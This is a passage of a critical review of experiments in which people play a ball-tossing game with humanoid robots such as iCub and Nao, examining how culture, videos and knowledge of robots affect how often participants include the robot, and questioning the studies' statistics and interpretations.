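Nationality did not predict how often people threw to iCub, but collectivism did. The logistic regression gave a coefficient of 0.15 per point on the collectivism scale, which means each point multiplies the odds of a throw to iCub by about 1.16. For someone who throws to iCub 50% of the time, one more point raises that to about 54%.

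This estimate is probably less certain than the published statistics suggest. Each person made dozens of throws, and someone who favors one side of the screen will do so repeatedly, so the throws are not independent. Marchesi and colleagues describe no adjustment for this in their model. They also discarded 43% of the trials because participants had pressed a key less than a tenth of a second after the signal to throw, too soon to be reacting to it. But the signal only told people when to throw, so those who pressed early had still chosen a player. An average of just over 50 throws per person remained, of which four percentage points is about two throws.

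Because the game was fair, it is also unclear why throwing to iCub should count as including it. Every extra throw to the robot is one that Davide doesn't get. A participant who throws to iCub 60 times out of 100 is leaving Davide slightly out, which is hard to explain as a wish for harmony. Perhaps some participants didn't warm to Davide, who appeared to everyone as a young white man. The researchers say later studies should examine whether the human player's ethnicity affects people's choices.

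Chinese participants who credited robots with more of a mind on the other questionnaire threw to iCub less often. Each additional point was associated with a drop from, for example, 50% of throws to about 48% (coefficient −0.09). British participants showed no such relationship. Marchesi and colleagues suggest that in a collectivist culture, someone with a "mind of one's own" may seem less like a member of the group.

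That explanation treats Chinese participants as collectivists because of their nationality, although the main finding was that personal values mattered and nationality didn't. A better test would be whether ascribing a mind to robots reduces throws to the robot among people who score high on collectivism, wherever they come from. The evidence that the two nationalities differed was also weak (p = 0.04, just under the usual 0.05 threshold).

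The researchers also acknowledge a result that they think conflicts with their account. After the game, participants chose among four pictures that showed iCub and the human player at different distances from each other, and Chinese participants saw the two as less close than British participants did. But the pictures measure how close the other two players seem to each other, and a participant might feel close to iCub while seeing it as quite unlike the human player.

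Cecilia Roselli, who worked on all three Genoa studies, later ran a similar fair game at the University of Milano-Bicocca. In *Culture and anthropomorphism towards robots in middle school students* (Roselli, Lapomarda and colleagues, 2026), pupils aged 11 to 14 sat at a table and played with an experimenter and Nao, a 58-centimeter-tall humanoid robot. The 74 pupils in the analysis threw to Nao 51% of the time. Collectivism again predicted throws to the robot, but a collectivism score one point higher raised a pupil's chance of throwing to Nao only from 50% to about 52%. Whether pupils credited robots with a mind did not predict their throws.

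Pupils who valued achievement and assertiveness more also threw to Nao slightly more often. The researchers suggest that these pupils may have seen the robot as the most efficient player, in which case the throws would reflect its usefulness rather than any social bond. They describe both effects as tiny and caution that throws alone cannot show that pupils saw Nao as a social entity.

### When the other player leaves iCub out

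In the 2022 study, the human avatar soon stopped throwing to iCub. Roselli and colleagues analyzed data from 147 people, about half with a technical background, mostly in engineering or computer science. Everyone played the game twice, making 100 throws each time, and watched one of two 40-second videos in between. The first presented iCub as a machine, with people mounting it on its platform and calibrating it. The second presented it as an intentional agent carrying out a goal-directed action. The researchers expected the second video to make people throw to iCub more.

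The table shows the average share of throws that went to iCub.

| Video | Participants' background | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCub as a machine | General | 51.5% | 56.6% |
| iCub as a machine | Technical | 53.0% | 59.3% |
| iCub as intentional | General | 50.6% | 53.7% |
| iCub as intentional | Technical | 52.9% | 57.7% |

Across participants of both backgrounds, the share of throws to iCub rose from 52.2% to 58% after the machine video and from 51.8% to 55.7% after the intentional video. Only the first rise was statistically significant (p = 0.06 for the second). Roselli and colleagues conclude that people were more willing to include the robot after seeing it as a machine. Technical background made no significant difference.

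The conclusion goes against the researchers' prediction, but it depends on a very small difference. The rise was 5.8 percentage points with the machine video and 3.9 with the intentional one, a difference of about two throws in a hundred.

Even this is doubtful, because participants differed so much from one another. In the second game, the standard deviation of people's shares was between 15 and 18 points. With about 73 people per video, the difference between the two group averages has a standard error of about 2.7 points. The observed difference was 2.3 points, which could easily arise by chance. Roselli and colleagues nevertheless report it as highly significant (p < 0.001). Their model is supposed to account for differences between people, so it is unclear how it produced such a low p-value.

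Two of the published coefficients also lie outside their confidence intervals, which is impossible for an ordinary interval built around the estimate. The coefficient for the change after the intentional video is −0.03, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.13. A negative coefficient would mean throws fell, but the percentages show they rose. The coefficient for the difference between the two groups before any video is 0.10, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.09. These may only be typing errors, but the first affects the claim that throws did not rise after the intentional video.

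The evidence that people threw to iCub more in the second game is much stronger. The overall share rose from about 52% to 57%, with increases in all four rows of the table. But everyone saw a video about iCub, so we can't tell whether the videos caused the rise. Participants had also watched the human avatar ignore the robot throughout the first game, and some may have decided to make up for it, whichever video they saw. A group that watched an unrelated video between the two games would have helped to separate these possibilities.

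People compensated only partly for the robot's exclusion. Even 58% is well short of the two throws in three that would have let both players catch the ball equally often. In the first game, people hardly compensated. They threw to the excluded iCub 52% of the time, which is very close to the 51% that the Italian pupils threw to Nao when everyone played fairly, although the robots, age groups and settings were too different for a strict comparison.

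### Why a machine might be easier to include

Roselli and colleagues offer two explanations for the apparent advantage of the machine video. People may already think of robots as machines, so a video of iCub being calibrated confirms what they expect. They may then be more willing to play with a robot that behaves as expected than with one that surprises them.

The second explanation draws on the Computers Are Social Actors framework, according to which people apply to technology the social habits they have learned with humans. For this to happen, the technology must give enough social cues and seem to act for itself rather than pass on someone else's messages. The researchers suggest that iCub may have seemed more autonomous after the machine video. That seems unlikely, since a robot that people are mounting and calibrating surely looks less autonomous than one pursuing a goal. The researchers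 also acknowledge that experience with technology should matter under this framework, but it didn't in their study.

The explanation based on expectations is more plausible, but the study measured neither what participants expected nor whether the intentional video made iCub seem more intentional. The researchers asked people how many humans and robots they had seen and what title they would give the video, which showed only that they had paid attention. A short film of a robot performing an action may not change anyone's view of its mind. The difference was also only two throws in a hundred, so there may be no real effect to explain.

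### Playing with the physical robot

Roselli, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Social Inclusion of Humanoid Robots*, moved the game from the screen to a room with the physical iCub. The other player, a person working with the researchers, had instructions to exclude the robot. Participants played once, then learned about iCub's mechanics and software, and played again.

Participants re-included the robot equally often before and after the lesson. Roselli and colleagues conclude that people tend to include robots regardless of what they know about how robots work. The 2022 study is consistent with this, since technical background made no difference there. The 2024 study is a more direct test because it compared the same people before and after the lesson, whereas engineers may differ from other people in many ways besides their knowledge of robots.

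The unchanged throws are hard to reconcile with the 2022 interpretation, however. If seeing iCub as a machine makes people more willing to include it, a lesson on its mechanics and software should have made them throw to it more often. The lesson's effect may have been too small to detect, or people may already have been throwing to the physical robot so often that they could hardly throw to it more. But the simplest explanation is that the machine video's advantage in 2022 was due to chance.

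Throws to the robot also did not rise in the second game, although they had online. Exclusion may be more obvious when a person at the same table ignores the robot, so participants may have started compensating earlier. They may also have been more considerate because the confederate could see them. To measure how much of their behavior was a response to the exclusion, researchers would need to compare these games with ones in which the confederate plays fairly with the same robot.

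### What a throw to the robot might mean

The Genoa researchers treat throws to iCub as a sign that people see it as a member of their group. But a person can share the ball out of fairness, without feeling any connection to the player who was left out. If fairness explains the throws, participants should also share the ball with a stranger they don't particularly like.

Research by other groups suggests that people respond to the exclusion of a robot much as they do to the exclusion of a person. In *How low can you still go?*, Marinucci, Pagliaro and colleagues (2025) had people watch a Cyberball game in which humans either included or excluded a robot. When the humans excluded it, observers attributed more negative emotions to the robot, felt worse themselves and judged the humans more harshly. In a second experiment, with 172 people, responses to an excluded robot and an excluded human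 did not differ. In a third, which simulated exclusion on social media, the robot's human-like features made no difference.

Unlike these observers, people in a related experiment could influence who got the ball. In *Humans mindlessly treat AI virtual agents as social beings*, by Zhou, Porat and Van Zalk, 244 people saw another human either exclude an AI agent or play fairly with it. Brogan reports in *Humans protect AI bots from playtime exclusion, finds Imperial study* that participants sympathized with the excluded agent and protected it. The agent existed only on a screen, so this response evidently does not require a robot body.

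Participants may also throw to iCub to punish the person who has been ignoring it, as the harsher judgments of the humans in Marinucci's experiments suggest. In a three-player game, throwing to iCub also means not throwing to that person, so the data would look the same whether a participant wanted to punish the person or help the robot. Adding a fourth player who treats everyone fairly would distinguish the two motives. A participant punishing the excluder would throw less to that player alone, while one who only wanted to help iCub could throw less to both humans.

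Curiosity could also make people throw to a robot, especially if they had never played with one before. In *How Dare You, iCub?* (Cocchella, Mongile and colleagues, 2026), iCub and a human confederate excluded the participants themselves, and one of them later partly re-included them. Participants who had never met iCub tended to favor it regardless of which player re-included them. Curiosity explains this better than group membership does, because it's strange to treat a robot as one of the group while it is leaving you out. Participants who had met iCub before tended to favor the player who had not re-included them, perhaps to win that player back.

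Children can react in a similar way. The Interactive Technologies Institute's *Robotic ostracism and children* (2024) describes an experiment in which children who watched robots exclude another child felt left out and powerless, but were still curious to play with the robots afterward. Curiosity can't fully explain why people throw to the robot, though. It should have made the Italian pupils favor Nao even in a fair game, but they threw to it barely more than half the time. It should also fade with repetition, but throws to iCub rose in the second game in 2022. The video may have renewed people's interest, however.

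A person can feel excluded by a robot without wanting to include one. In *Excluded by Robots* (Erel, Cohen and colleagues, 2021), 36 people played a physical ball game with two non-humanoid robots, one shaped like a desk lamp and the other a ball rolling on a dome. Participants who received only 4 of the 39 throws felt rejected and ignored. In *Beyond Attention* (Arlinghaus, Ashok and colleagues, 2025), 35 people took part in mock job interviews and felt more excluded the less attention the robot interviewer gave them. Both experiments were about people's need for attention from others and did not measure whether people would share the ball with a robot.

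Finally, participants may throw to the robot because they think the researchers want them to. Cyberball researchers often hide the purpose of the game to prevent this. *Social exclusion increases interpersonal distance through need threat*, for example, told participants that the game tested mental visualization. In the 2022 study, people saw the human avatar ignore iCub, watched a video about iCub, answered questions about it and then played the game again. Many could have guessed that the researchers were interested in how they treated the robot, and wanting to cooperate would have led them to throw to it more after either video.

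The half-second limit on each throw was not enough to prevent this, because people could choose a player before the signal came. The many early key presses in the 2021 game suggest that they often did. A stronger check would be to ask participants afterward what they thought the study was about and compare those who guessed correctly with those who didn't. The researchers could also have the human avatar exclude a second human in some games. If participants compensated that person as much as they did iCub, they would probably be following a general rule of fairness, whereas curiosity or a guess about the study's purpose would be more likely if they compensated only iCub.
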